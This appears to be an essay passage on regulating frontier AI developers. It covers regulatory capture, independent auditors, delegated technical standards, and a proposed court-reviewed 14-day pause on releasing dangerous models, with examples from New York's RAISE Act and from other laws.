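Complicated rules can help large firms because compliance has fixed costs. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites initially used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. Google gained relative to its smaller rivals. An AI law that required every developer to hire lawyers, security staff and auditors could have a similar effect.

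The state laws address this fairly well by applying their main duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. But a revenue threshold exempts a rich company that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally defined large developers by computing power, then switched to California's revenue test. A law could cover companies that exceed a threshold for either revenue or spending on training.

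Regulators also depend on companies for expertise. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. AI regulators may be even more dependent. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the federal AI testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models with its own staff, shows that a government can hire people with the necessary skills.

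Lobbying can weaken a law before any regulator exists. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, and *Time* reported in 2023 that parts of the AI Act later changed in the direction OpenAI wanted. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor then negotiated an amendment that cut both by 90%. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed it on 27 March 2026. These events are consistent with capture but don't prove it, since a governor might sincerely want New York's law to match California's. The final version also kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office that can add reporting duties.

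Leaving AI unregulated would not avoid the problem of regulatory capture, because companies that can capture a regulator can also persuade a legislature to pass no AI laws, and then they answer to nobody. Choosing institutions that are hard to capture makes more sense.

There is unusually good evidence for having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Auditing AI for safety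 is harder than measuring pollution, but the auditors face the same temptation to please whoever hires them. Illinois lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, though it bans payments that depend on the result. A bill in Congress from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would have the government assign the testers, according to Kornbluh.

It also helps if others besides the regulator can enforce the law. Kornbluh wants citizens to be able to sue, as American environmental laws allow, so that a violation can still reach court if a captured agency ignores it. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and California leaves penalties to its attorney general. Companies reasonably fear many weak claims. To limit these, a legislature could require citizens to give the attorney general 60 days' notice and let them sue only if the state does nothing, which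 is roughly how the environmental laws work.

### Whether legislatures are too slow

The RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. If a company improves its models at twice the earlier pace, as METR found at Anthropic, it will make as much progress in that time as would previously have taken three years. Some people conclude that only executives, in government or in companies, can act quickly enough.

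Legislatures can act quickly in a crisis. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But few members had time to read it properly, and the government later used section 215 of the act to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. A better approach is for legislatures to decide the main questions before a crisis and leave the details to people who can revise them quickly.

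Under delegated standards, the legislature sets the aim, the limits and the penalties, and an expert body writes the technical rules. Senator Mark Kelly's proposal, as Kornbluh describes it, would give federal scientific, health and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each, similar to the safety levels for biology laboratories. California delegates less, because its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

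Experts can miss deadlines too, especially if the industry prefers delay. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency was late, a ban on burying the untreated waste would automatically take effect. This gave companies a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency largely met its deadlines. An AI law could similarly forbid the release of models above a certain size until standards for them exist.

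Delegation gives unelected officials more power, so legislators need a way to overrule them. In Britain, some urgent regulations take effect at once but lapse unless both houses of Parliament approve them within a fixed period, often 28 days. This vote can come too late to matter, and during the covid pandemic members of Parliament sometimes debated rules that ministers had already replaced. In the United States, under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision by a vote of one house. It can, however, set a date when a delegated power will end unless Congress passes another law to continue it.

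Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress renewed section 215 several times without much difficulty. But after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of telephone records in 2013, the approaching expiry date forced a debate, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. It let the section lapse in 2020.

### A pause that lapses unless others renew it

Suppose that Congress wants officials to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model within a day, but does not want them to keep that power over it for long. The law could work as follows:

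1. Trigger: the agency assigns three evaluators to each new frontier model. If two of them find that it passes a published danger mark, such as helping novices to make a pathogen, the agency must pause its release for 14 days and give the company written reasons. Officials cannot spare a company they like or pause one they dislike.
2. Court: the pause ends on day 14 unless a judge who has seen the full evidence and heard the company decides that the finding is probably correct. The judge may then extend the pause to day 90.
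3. Legislature: by day 60 the agency shows the full evidence to a committee with members from both parties. The pause ends on day 90 unless Congress passes a law to extend it, for at most a year. The law must cover every model with the same ability, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named company by statute.
4. Report: within 30 days of the end of the pause, the agency publishes what it did and why, without the dangerous details. An inspector from outside the agency checks the account.

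The evaluators supply information, the agency and the company must justify themselves in court, and the judge and then Congress decide whether the pause continues. Both the agency and the company are accountable, because a judge can end a bad order within two weeks and the report will show who made it.

Court review of pauses matters because evaluators will make mistakes. If four of ten 90-day pauses were unjustified, those four would cause 360 days of needless delay. If a judge ended three of them on day 14, the total would fall to 132 days. But if the judge also wrongly ended one of the six justified pauses, a dangerous model would reach the public. The law could reduce that danger by keeping the pause in place for ten more days while the agency appealed.

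A more serious objection is that Congress often fails to act, so a dangerous model could be released on day 90 because of an unrelated dispute. Congress could guarantee a vote by a fixed day with no filibuster, as it has done for trade agreements, though a president could still veto the extension. For open weights, which nobody can recall, the law might let a judge extend the pause 90 days at a time until Congress votes. That would give judges more power than some people would like, but they would have to hear new evidence each time.

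Officials may also try to avoid the deadlines. A 1973 law requires presidents to end military hostilities within about 60 days unless Congress approves them, and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities". An official who wanted to avoid a judge could ask a developer to wait, as the government asked OpenAI to do in June 2026. AI law should therefore treat any official request to delay a release as an order, so that the 14 days begin when the request is made.
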